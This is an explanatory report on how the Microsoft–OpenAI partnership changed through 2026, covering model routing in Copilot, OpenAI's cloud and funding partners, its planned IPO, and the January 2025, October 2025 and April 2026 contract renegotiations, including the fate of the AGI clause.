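In *微软财报会实录* (2026), 东方财富网's Chinese transcript of Microsoft's October earnings call, Nadella said that 90% of Copilot queries used an automatic mode, in which Microsoft's software picks a model for each task. He did not say how often it picked OpenAI's. The State of AI, a newsletter, reported in July that Microsoft was sending work in its own products to MAI models wherever they matched or beat the alternative. Because Microsoft chooses the model for most Copilot queries, it can move work away from OpenAI without users having to change their habits.

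Nadella also said in October that Microsoft's security model handled more than 40% of the scans by its code scanner, a substantial share of one specialised product's work. In GitHub Copilot, 3 million people had used Microsoft's small coding model in the previous month. Microsoft reported 50 million GitHub Copilot users in July but did not say how many were active. Many of those who tried Microsoft's model will also have used OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

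The figures for Azure count customers and don't measure how much they use the models. Microsoft said in April that more than 10,000 customers had used more than one model on Foundry, its service for building software with AI models. The number using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had doubled in a quarter. Foundry had 100,000 customers in all by July, so perhaps a tenth had tried a second model. For some, that second model may also have been OpenAI's. Revenue from open-source models on Foundry grew tenfold over the year to October, but Microsoft did not give the starting figure.

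Nadella suggested a better test in a September podcast interview, reported by the Chinese technology writer 林 (2026) in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*. He advised companies to measure how well their AI systems work and then swap the underlying model. If the results collapse, the company is tied to the original model. What Microsoft has published suggests that it would pass this test for common Excel tasks, image generation and routine coding, but it has not published what would happen to Copilot as a whole without OpenAI.

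Microsoft has designed its products to keep memory, context and tools separate from the model, so its engineers can change the model without rebuilding the product. "Every model is substitutable," Nadella told investors on Microsoft's July call. The design does allow Microsoft to substitute another model, but it does not guarantee that the substitute will be as good.

### Why Microsoft keeps using OpenAI's models

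Microsoft can use Claude or train its own models without losing access to OpenAI's, which its licence keeps available to 2032. It can move the easy work to cheaper models and keep using OpenAI's for the rest, so its continued use of OpenAI's models is poor evidence that it couldn't manage without them.

Nadella's explanation is that customers should use whichever model suits each task. Asked in July how Microsoft would benefit if companies moved to open or custom models, he said "there's no reason not to" use frontier models, and that companies can use several. He also argued that relying on a single model is risky because it may refuse a request, or cause a problem that only a different model can fix. Suleyman wrote the same day that any model a business depends on could disappear, and listed a "business or policy misalignment" among the possible causes. He named no company, but such a misalignment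 could arise between Microsoft and OpenAI.

OpenAI's models also bring in customers. In October, Nadella said Azure's OpenAI service had benefited directly from major advances in those models. If Microsoft stopped selling them, some customers would probably buy them from OpenAI or another cloud company.

Computing power is another reason. Nadella said in June that Microsoft had to divide scarce chips among cloud customers, its own products and its research, according to *微软CEO深度访谈*, 卜's Chinese account of his interview with the newsletter Stratechery. Microsoft can't earn money from Azure customers on chips that are training an MAI model. While the licence lasts, it can use the results of OpenAI's most expensive training runs without repeating them.

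This helps explain why Microsoft is content to stay a little behind. Nadella said in October that Microsoft aims to match the leading models within three to six months of their release, at a much lower training cost. Suleyman has said there is no urgent gap to fill because Microsoft already has OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to The Executive Brief's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft was “set free” from OpenAI six months ago*. The plan works well as long as somebody else supplies the frontier model. Without access to new models from either company, Microsoft would be several months behind its competitors even if it met its target.

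Losing OpenAI alone would do less damage. If Microsoft did not want a new OpenAI model in Copilot because of its price, quality or safety, it could keep an earlier OpenAI model, use its own models for common tasks and send the hardest work to Claude. Microsoft would pay more for some of that work and might lose customers who wanted the new model, but Copilot would work almost as well as before.

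## How far can OpenAI now do without Microsoft's cloud, customers and money?

By the end of 2026, OpenAI no longer needed Microsoft's money, and it could reach most customers without Microsoft's help. It still needed Microsoft's computers, because other suppliers had not finished building most of the enormous computing capacity they had promised.

### Who supplies OpenAI's computers

In January 2025, OpenAI, the American software and cloud company Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a venture to build AI data centres in the United States. The partners planned to spend $100 billion at first and up to $500 billion by 2029, on data centres that would use about 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of ten large nuclear power plants. Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity began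 the same day and ended that October.

At the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI pays to use chips that Oracle owns. Oracle leases the site from a group of developers and investors that includes the data centre company Crusoe.

OpenAI also signed contracts with cloud companies outside the venture. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, announced three in 2025, worth up to $22.4 billion in total. Google Cloud became a supplier the same year, even though Google's Gemini models compete with OpenAI's. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Three months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would add $100 billion to the deal over eight years and use about 2 GW of Trainium capacity. Trainium is Amazon's cheaper alternative to Nvidia's AI chips.

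The table shows the main deals. The Oracle figure comes from press reports of September 2025.

| Partner | Date | Size | Term | Capacity running in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate (SoftBank, Oracle, MGX) | January 2025 | Up to $500 billion, about 10 GW | To 2029 | 0.82 GW at Abilene |
| Oracle | 2025 | About $300 billion | About five years from 2027 | Counted under Stargate |
| CoreWeave | March to September 2025 | Up to $22.4 billion | About five years for the first contract | Unclear |
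| Google Cloud | 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unclear |
| AWS | November 2025 | $38 billion | Seven years | Unclear |
| AWS extension | February 2026 | $100 billion, including about 2 GW of Trainium | Eight years | Unclear |

The Abilene figure comes from *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite and drone images, regulatory filings and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at Abilene uses 824 megawatts (MW) and can do the work of about a million Nvidia H100 chips. The 824 MW is about 8% of the 10 GW that the partners announced. The shortfall is a little smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI leaves out the power for cooling, which companies often include when they announce a site. With cooling included, Abilene is probably not far short of the 1.2 GW that Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure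 Tracker* lists as planned for the site.

Planned computing capacity is easy to mistake for working capacity. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) described Abilene as operational and able to deliver 5.5 GW, more than six times Epoch AI's later estimate. The 5.5 GW was probably the planned total for several sites that Oracle was developing.

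Amazon's progress is harder to judge because there appears to be no public figure for how much of its capacity OpenAI is using. Amazon aimed to have all the capacity under the first AWS contract ready by the end of 2026. Part of the extension can't be running yet because it includes Trainium4, a new chip that Amazon will only start delivering in 2027.

### Plans that shrank or slipped

Stargate started slowly. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that the venture had not raised any of its $500 billion budget. A month later the partners named five more sites, bringing planned capacity to about 7 GW.

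OpenAI then dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and planned to put the extra capacity elsewhere, Epoch AI reported in spring 2026. Microsoft made its own deal with Crusoe for the 900 MW site next door. OpenAI may eventually use that site, but only if Microsoft rents it out.

Two of the largest sites should reach full size only at the end of 2028. In Shackelford County, near Abilene, Epoch AI found no working capacity in April 2026 and projected 2 GW by late 2028. Construction was well under way by October. Thomas (2026) reports in the Cleanview newsletter that in November Texas gave the energy company VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines on the site, enough for about 2.6 GW. VoltaGrid's earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. For the other site, in New Mexico, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects the equivalent of 5.1 million H100 chips by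 the end of 2028, about five times as many as at Abilene.

Politics may further delay OpenAI's data centres. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, said during her campaign that she would pause permits for data centres until the state had new rules. After the November elections, OpenAI discussed revising the capacity it expects in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). Abroad, OpenAI signed a letter of intent in October 2025 for a data centre in Patagonia, but the project showed no sign of progress by May 2026.

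OpenAI added to its plans in August 2026 by leasing a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus would be as large as Stargate's entire original target. Given how long Abilene has taken, OpenAI probably won't be able to use most of it for years.

OpenAI's research would probably survive the loss of Azure, because the Abilene data center is large enough to train a frontier model. ChatGPT would suffer more, since it needs enough computers every day to serve all its users. OpenAI's own products still ran on Azure in February 2026, according to GeekWire, and the company has promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. It doesn't seem to publish how it divides its work between clouds.

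OpenAI no longer depends on Microsoft to grow. When ChatGPT ran short of computing capacity in the winter of 2022–23, OpenAI could turn only to Microsoft. In 2026 it could go to Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave or Google without Microsoft's permission, though it might have to wait for them to build the capacity.

### Selling without Microsoft

OpenAI has never needed Microsoft to find users for ChatGPT. People sign up with OpenAI directly, and companies can buy a business version from its sales staff. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said in November 2026 that most of the company's revenue came from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

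Apple gave OpenAI another route to consumers. In June 2024, Apple announced that Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, would be able to pass questions to ChatGPT. Apple reportedly paid nothing for this, so OpenAI gained mainly publicity and a chance to sell subscriptions. The deal did little for OpenAI's sales to large companies, where Microsoft's help mattered most. In January 2026, Apple chose Google's Gemini models as the basis for a new version of Siri.

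A large company often keeps its data with one cloud provider and prefers to buy AI models through the same account, because its lawyers and security staff have already approved the supplier. A company that used AWS could buy Claude this way on Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, but not OpenAI's API, which was exclusive to Azure. In an April 2026 memo, OpenAI's revenue chief said the Microsoft partnership had limited OpenAI's reach among enterprises.

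The complaint is plausible, though a sales executive has an obvious reason to blame a contract for lost sales. Anthropic sold Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and by August 2026 it had overtaken OpenAI on revenue, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Claude's popularity with programmers may explain more of that lead than its availability on three clouds.

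OpenAI had already found a partial way around the restriction. In February 2026 Azure still had exclusive rights to OpenAI's "stateless" API, in which a program sends a prompt, receives an answer and disconnects. But OpenAI and Amazon announced a "stateful" service for Bedrock, which keeps a record of earlier work so that an AI agent can continue a long project. Microsoft reportedly considered suing over the Amazon deal, though it said publicly that its agreements with OpenAI had always allowed such collaborations.

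This distinction is no longer needed because the exclusive terms ended in April, and OpenAI can now sell its ordinary API through other clouds. There appears to be no public figure for how much it has sold this way, so it is too early to say how many customers it lost because of the old rule.

The February deal also made AWS the only outside cloud company that can distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI accepted this exclusive arrangement two months before it got out of the old one. The new one is much narrower, since it covers one product and OpenAI can still sell that product itself.

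Microsoft still benefits when Amazon sells Frontier. At the time of the deal, Frontier ran on Azure no matter who sold it, and Microsoft's revenue share included OpenAI's income from partnerships with other cloud providers.

If Microsoft stopped selling OpenAI's models, companies that rely on Azure would face the inconvenience that AWS customers faced before April. Some would switch to Claude, which Azure also offers, and others would buy from OpenAI directly. OpenAI would lose some sales, but probably far fewer than it would have lost in early 2023, when it was much smaller.

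### Money from Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia

Microsoft once provided nearly all the capital in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it was raising $110 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia. Microsoft had an option to join the round but had not used it by then. Amazon's share was nearly four times the $13 billion that Microsoft had promised OpenAI by 2023.

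The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before their investment. By June its valuation was $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The $122 billion difference suggests that other investors added about $12 billion to the original $110 billion.

SoftBank was already a major backer and had led a $40 billion round in 2025. In April 2025 it said it expected to borrow the first $10 billion of its share of that round from the Japanese bank Mizuho and other lenders. SoftBank planned to pay its $30 billion in three instalments, as did Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026).

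Amazon attached more conditions. It agreed to pay $15 billion by the end of March 2026 and could choose when to pay the other $35 billion. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying it would have to pay if OpenAI reached "specified milestones" or listed its shares on a stock market. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies ended their collaboration agreement.

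Amazon removed the details of the milestones from the public version of the contract. Before the companies signed, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that AGI was one possible trigger. Altman later told CNBC, "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the milestone was something else. But Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, so his answer doesn't rule out that Amazon's contract made a payment depend on reaching AGI.

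The milestone hardly mattered, because Amazon paid early. 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese summary of Amazon's quarterly filing, reports that Amazon bought $13.7 billion of shares in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion soon afterwards. Amazon now owns about 5% of OpenAI.

张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, relays a Financial Times report that neither trigger had occurred. People familiar with the deal told the newspaper that Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their contract in April. If so, Microsoft could still hold up another investor's money for OpenAI as late as spring 2026. Amazon was paying partly for a cloud partnership and wanted assurance that Microsoft couldn't block it.

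Amazon also gave up some of its leverage by paying early. While Amazon still owed $35 billion, OpenAI had a strong reason to keep the collaboration going. Amazon can no longer threaten to withhold that money, although it can still decide whether to invest again.

### Waiting for a stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock market. A listing would let it raise money from investors who don't also sell it chips or cloud services. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", though he didn't blame the markets (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027.

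Until then OpenAI has to raise money privately, and this has become harder. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors were less interested than it had hoped, and it cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), which names no source. OpenAI had not completed the smaller round by the start of December.

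This looks more like a disagreement about price than a refusal to invest. Even the lower valuation is nearly 50% above June's $852 billion, and OpenAI could presumably find more buyers by asking for less. But it can't wait as long for a better offer as a profitable company could, because its losses were widening in August and it has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to its computing suppliers. If investors stayed away for a year, OpenAI would probably have to cut back its data centre plans.

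Microsoft is one of the few companies that could fill such a funding gap, so its money could become important again. For now, it is one of many possible investors, and OpenAI can turn it down.

### What OpenAI now needs from Amazon, Oracle and SoftBank

Amazon now owns part of OpenAI, rents computers to it and sells its products, as Microsoft did in 2023. It also plans to use customised OpenAI models in its own applications. As with Microsoft, the money is circular, since Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI agreed to spend $138 billion on AWS.

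Trainium, Amazon's own chip, could make Amazon hard to leave. OpenAI can rent Nvidia's chips from any large cloud company, but software written for them needs a lot of adaptation to run well on Trainium. OpenAI's move to Azure after 2019 was slow, and the more work it moves to Trainium, the longer it would take to move away again.

Amazon has also committed up to $33 billion to another AI developer, Anthropic, and had paid $18 billion of that by the end of July, according to 张's account. Anthropic was already training Claude on Trainium when OpenAI signed up. If Amazon ran short of chips, it would have to choose between two competing customers, both of which it partly owns. OpenAI would have been in a similar position at Microsoft, where it competes with Microsoft's own AI teams for computers.

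Oracle matters most for computing power that already exists. It owns the chips at Abilene, OpenAI's largest known site outside Azure, and will own those in New Mexico. Neither company could easily threaten to end the relationship. OpenAI could lose its best substitute for Microsoft's computers. Oracle would struggle to replace OpenAI, because it is filling huge data centres for that one customer and few other companies could rent that much capacity at short notice.

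SoftBank provides OpenAI with money and, through SB Energy, land and buildings, so OpenAI is vulnerable to problems with SoftBank's finances. A lender that lost confidence in SoftBank could delay both an investment in OpenAI and the construction of OpenAI's largest campus.

OpenAI is still in a better position than in 2023, when one company provided nearly all its capital and all its computing and could veto changes to its structure. Amazon can't stop OpenAI from renting more computers from Oracle, and SoftBank can't stop it from selling through Google. But the new partners have mostly promised computers for 2027 and later. OpenAI would have to slow its growth if one of them pulled out, but if Microsoft did, it might not be able to keep ChatGPT running for all its current users.

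## How did each renegotiation change the contract, and who gained?

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract three times between January 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI gained the freedom to buy computing and sell its models wherever it liked. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights but secured access to OpenAI's models until 2032, a large block of shares and a promise of $250 billion in Azure orders. Microsoft did best in October 2025, when OpenAI needed its consent before the end of the year.

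The table compares the three agreements. Details marked "reported" come only from the press. The rest come from the companies' announcements or the history above, except for Microsoft's earlier limits on building AGI, which the October announcement implies. The companies also announced a non-binding memorandum in September 2025, which they did not publish, and issued a joint statement in February 2026, but neither changed the contract.

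| Term | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Microsoft has a right of first refusal on new capacity | No right of first refusal; OpenAI will buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Azure is the "primary" cloud, and products ship there first, with an exception |
| API sales | API runs only on Azure | Only on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
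| IP licence | Exclusive, to 2030 | Models and products to 2032, exclusive until AGI; research methods to 2030 or AGI | Models and products to 2032, non-exclusive; research methods not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Revenue share, about 20% (reported) | Continue until a panel verifies AGI | Same percentage to 2030, up to a cap of $38 billion (size reported) |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Revenue share, percentage not public | Continue until a panel verifies AGI | None |
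| AGI clause | OpenAI alone can declare AGI, which would cost Microsoft its rights (reported) | A panel must verify AGI; Microsoft would lose its exclusivity, revenue share and access to research methods | AGI no longer affects the revenue share |
| Microsoft's freedom to build AGI | Restricted | Free, with size limits on models built with OpenAI's technology | Not mentioned |
| Equity | Claim on a capped share of profits | About 27% of the company | "Major shareholder", no new figure |

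### January 2025: the right of first refusal

Until January 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to use anyone else's computers. On the day OpenAI and its partners launched Stargate, Microsoft announced that it would accept a right of first refusal over new capacity instead. OpenAI could then rent 100,000 new chips from Oracle, for example, only if Microsoft had first declined to supply them.

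The value of this right depended on details that Microsoft did not publish. If Microsoft had to match Oracle's price and delivery date, OpenAI could use Oracle's offer to get better terms from Microsoft. But if Microsoft could take months to decide, Oracle might not bother to make an offer.

Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build more of its own capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". This wording suggests that Microsoft cared more about hosting the models customers use than about hosting training. A company that comes to Azure for OpenAI's API may also buy storage and databases, while a training run earns Microsoft only the fee for the computers. The API stayed exclusive to Azure, and the IP licence and revenue share continued until the contract ended in 2030. OpenAI also made a large new commitment to buy Azure services, but Microsoft did not disclose the amount.

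Microsoft probably gave up little that it wanted. Altman kept asking for more computers, and under the old rule Microsoft had to build them all or hold back a company it had invested billions in. Now it could leave the riskiest projects to Oracle and SoftBank.

### What the AGI clause could do

The AGI clause was a set of contract terms that would change Microsoft's rights if OpenAI reached AGI, giving OpenAI a possible way out of the partnership. Its origins go back to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner (quoted in Simon Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

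The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A court would have had trouble applying this definition. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most tasks or most of what employers pay for, and a system might beat people in tests long before companies could use it to replace them.

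Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reportedly reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. Willison cites a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

This was an odd definition of intelligence, but it protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could not end Microsoft's rights until it had technology good enough to pay Microsoft its full return. The companies could still have disagreed about whether OpenAI had met the test, which depended on what the systems *could* earn. OpenAI might have pointed to a forecast that Microsoft thought absurd.

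Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Accounts differ on what Microsoft would then have lost. Willison describes the clause as cancelling all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The 2019 wording suggests that Microsoft would have kept the older models but had no right to AGI itself. Even this smaller loss would have been serious, because few customers would pay much for an older model if OpenAI was selling AGI.

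In the summer of 2025 the two companies disagreed about how close AGI was. Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they would soon be able to declare it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by OODA Loop. Nadella doubted that anyone could reach that benchmark. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that he had dismissed AGI claims as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10%.

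Declaring AGI would have been risky for OpenAI. If the reported profit test applied, OpenAI would have had to argue that its systems could earn $100 billion while the company was losing money. Microsoft would almost certainly have gone to court. But the threat could worry Microsoft without being very likely to succeed, because Microsoft had built Copilot on OpenAI's models.

### OpenAI's deadline in 2025

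In 2025 OpenAI wanted to replace its capped-profit subsidiary with a more conventional company that could issue ordinary shares. It needed Microsoft's agreement, and some of its funding depended on completing the change by the end of the year. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* put the possible loss at up to $10 billion, while other accounts put it at half of the $40 billion round led by SoftBank. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also had to approve the change, so OpenAI could not wait until the last week of December to reach a deal with Microsoft.

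Microsoft could wait. If the talks failed, it would still have had its IP licence, its revenue share and the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API until 2030. Failure would have hurt Microsoft too, because it had invested heavily in OpenAI and relied on its models. But OpenAI would have lost more, and sooner, which gave Microsoft a great deal of leverage.

OpenAI also looked for a way to threaten Microsoft. In June 2025, its executives discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, asking federal regulators to review the contract, and running a public campaign against the company, according to Reuters' *OpenAI executives have discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior, WSJ reports* (2025). According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Weighs 'Nuclear Option' of Antitrust Complaint Against Microsoft*, OpenAI would probably argue that Microsoft was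 using its strength in cloud computing and its contract to suppress competition.

A complaint could have embarrassed Microsoft and encouraged regulators who were already looking at the partnership. But antitrust investigations often take years, and OpenAI had about six months. OpenAI would also have been accusing the company whose signature it needed. There is no sign that OpenAI filed a complaint, and the discussion may have reached the press because someone wanted Microsoft to hear about it.

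Tom's Hardware reported that the companies were also arguing about how much access Microsoft should have to the inner workings of OpenAI's models, and whether OpenAI could offer those models through Amazon and Google. They had not settled revenue sharing or the size of Microsoft's stake either.

On September 11, 2025, the companies announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding in a three-sentence statement that gave no terms (OpenAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) thought the memorandum made OpenAI's path to a stock market listing a little clearer. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations*, took the lack of detail as a sign that the companies had not resolved their disagreements. Both could be right, since the memorandum probably reassured investors that a deal was likely, but Microsoft could still have refused to sign one.

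### The October 2025 agreement

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft consented to a restructuring that made OpenAI's business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, or roughly 27% of the company. The stake would have been 32.5% without the most recent funding rounds. Microsoft now owned part of the company instead of a capped claim on its profits.

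Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing capacity, which it had held for nine months. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. That order was worth more to Microsoft than the right if Microsoft did not want to build everything OpenAI asked for.

The IP licence became longer, letting Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. Only the licence was certain to last that long, because Microsoft's exclusivity would end as soon as OpenAI reached AGI. Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, described the deal as extending the exclusive partnership to 2032, which would be true only if OpenAI did not reach AGI sooner.

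Microsoft's access to "research IP", the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, would end in 2030 or when OpenAI reached AGI, whichever came first. The definition confusingly covers models that OpenAI builds only for internal use but excludes model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Lockwood also found this distinction unclear. The distinction matters because a laboratory may use its best model internally for months before selling it, and Microsoft's right to see such a model might depend on how the companies read the definition.

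Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself or with another partner. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would have to stay within limits on computing power. The companies did not publish the limits but said they were much higher than the computing power used to train leading models at the time. Microsoft therefore had room to catch up with OpenAI, and the limits would matter only if it tried to train models with much more computing power than the leading ones used.

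OpenAI gained some freedom over its products. It could release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. These releases would otherwise have conflicted with an exclusive licence, because any cloud company can host an open-weight model. OpenAI could also sell its API to US national security customers on any cloud and keep its future consumer devices out of Microsoft's licence.

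Microsoft gained more from the October renegotiation. Before it, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's best technology whenever OpenAI declared AGI. The new contract gave it seven more years of access. OpenAI, the only one of the two negotiating under a deadline, kept some valuable terms, including control over when to start the AGI process. It also got the restructuring it needed most, which let it raise far more money over the following months.

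### Did the Amazon deal break the contract?

The October agreement also let OpenAI develop products with other companies. Joint products that were APIs had to run on Azure, but other joint products could run on any cloud. The companies published no definition of an API product, and four months later OpenAI and Amazon announced a service that was hard to classify.

The service was the "stateful" system for Amazon's Bedrock. It would store an AI agent's memories, its connections to other software and its users' permissions, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. With an ordinary "stateless" API, the customer's software must resend the earlier work with each request.

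OpenAI could argue that Amazon's customers were buying a complete working environment for agents, which is a different product from an API. Microsoft could reply that the new service was an API with some storage attached, because an agent still sends text to one of OpenAI's models and gets an answer every time it has to make a decision. Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group said in Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026) that OpenAI was trying to "exploit a loophole".

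On February 27, 2026, the day of the Amazon announcement, OpenAI and Microsoft tried to prevent a dispute by publishing a joint statement that their contract had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They said that any stateless API calls that came out of OpenAI's work with Amazon would run on Azure, as would OpenAI's agent platform, Frontier. Amazon's plan to serve its own Frontier customers through Bedrock seems to contradict this, but both could be true if customers used Bedrock to manage their agents while OpenAI's models ran on Azure. In that case, as Bickley pointed out, Microsoft would still get paid.

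The February joint statement may have weakened Microsoft's position. In October the companies had described Microsoft's right as "Azure API exclusivity", but in February they described it as covering only stateless APIs. The unpublished contract may have used the narrower term all along, but the statement made it easier for OpenAI to argue that the contract allowed a stateful service.

Less than three weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon. Microsoft's executives thought the two companies' approach would not work technically and would violate at least the spirit of the contract, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). "We will sue them if they breach it," said a person familiar with Microsoft's position. Publicly, a Microsoft spokesperson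 expressed confidence that OpenAI understood its legal obligation. The three companies were already negotiating and wanted a settlement before Frontier's launch.

Both sides had reasons to avoid a trial. A lawsuit could have delayed Frontier and put at risk the $35 billion that Amazon had not yet paid. But Microsoft would have been damaging a company it partly owned, with a stake of about a quarter. If Microsoft lost, OpenAI would have been free to sell through Amazon without giving it anything in return. The uncertainty gave Microsoft some leverage, but that leverage would have lasted only until a judge ruled. Microsoft never sued (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

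### April 2026: exclusivity ends

On April 27, 2026, the companies settled the dispute by dropping the rule that caused it. Under the new terms, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but OpenAI can now grant similar rights to others. The next day, OpenAI announced that Amazon would distribute its models, according to *An amicable split between OpenAI and Microsoft* (cafetechinenglish).

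In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products on Azure, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a revenue share at the same percentage as before. The companies have never published that percentage, but Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) and most other press reports give it as 20%.

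Microsoft and OpenAI have confirmed that OpenAI's payments are now capped, but they have not confirmed the amount. According to Reuters (2026), The Information reported a total cap of $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the deal. Reuters could not verify the report. The payments can continue until 2030 but will end sooner if OpenAI reaches the cap, which PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) expects to happen around 2028.

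Microsoft also kept the right to have OpenAI's new products launch on Azure before other clouds, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Both companies published this wording, so it is unlikely to be one company's typo. It is odd because a company that can't do something doesn't normally have a choice about it. Foley paraphrases it as "unable or unwilling", which is clearer but may not mean the same thing.

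Suppose OpenAI develops a product that needs a kind of chip Azure doesn't have, and Microsoft promises to install the chips within six months. If the "and" in the announcement means Microsoft must be both unable and unwilling to support the product, OpenAI would have to wait, because Microsoft has not refused. If the companies meant "or", OpenAI could launch on Amazon immediately. The announcement doesn't make clear which they meant, and it doesn't give a minimum lead time for Azure. OpenAI might therefore meet the requirement to launch first on Azure by launching there one day before it launches everywhere else.

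Microsoft's exclusivity was probably losing value by April. If companies increasingly used stateful services to run their agents, an exclusive right to the stateless API would cover less of the market. Microsoft could have spent a year in court defending that right. By settling, it got a permanent saving and kept its share of OpenAI's revenue. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, thinks this share still includes sales through other clouds. If so, Microsoft earns money when Amazon sells OpenAI's models, at least until OpenAI reaches the cap.

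### What happened to the expert panel?

The October agreement had changed the AGI clause to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft no longer had to rely on OpenAI's word, but it could not start the process itself, so OpenAI could reach AGI without declaring it.

OpenAI had some reason to make a declaration, because if the panel agreed, OpenAI could stop paying Microsoft and sell its API on any cloud. Microsoft had equally strong reasons to object, so a lot of money would have depended on the panel's judgment. The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or what evidence they would need.

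In February 2026 the companies said only that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. They did not say whether the definition still included the reported $100 billion profit test. They don't appear to have named anyone to the panel then or since.

Two months later, the April amendment made most of the panel's work pointless. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". If OpenAI declared AGI in 2027 and every expert on the panel agreed, it would still owe Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue up to the same cap. A declaration could no longer end Microsoft's exclusivity either, because it had already ended. OpenAI gave up a possible way to stop paying early in return for a fixed end date, which the October agreement had not given it.

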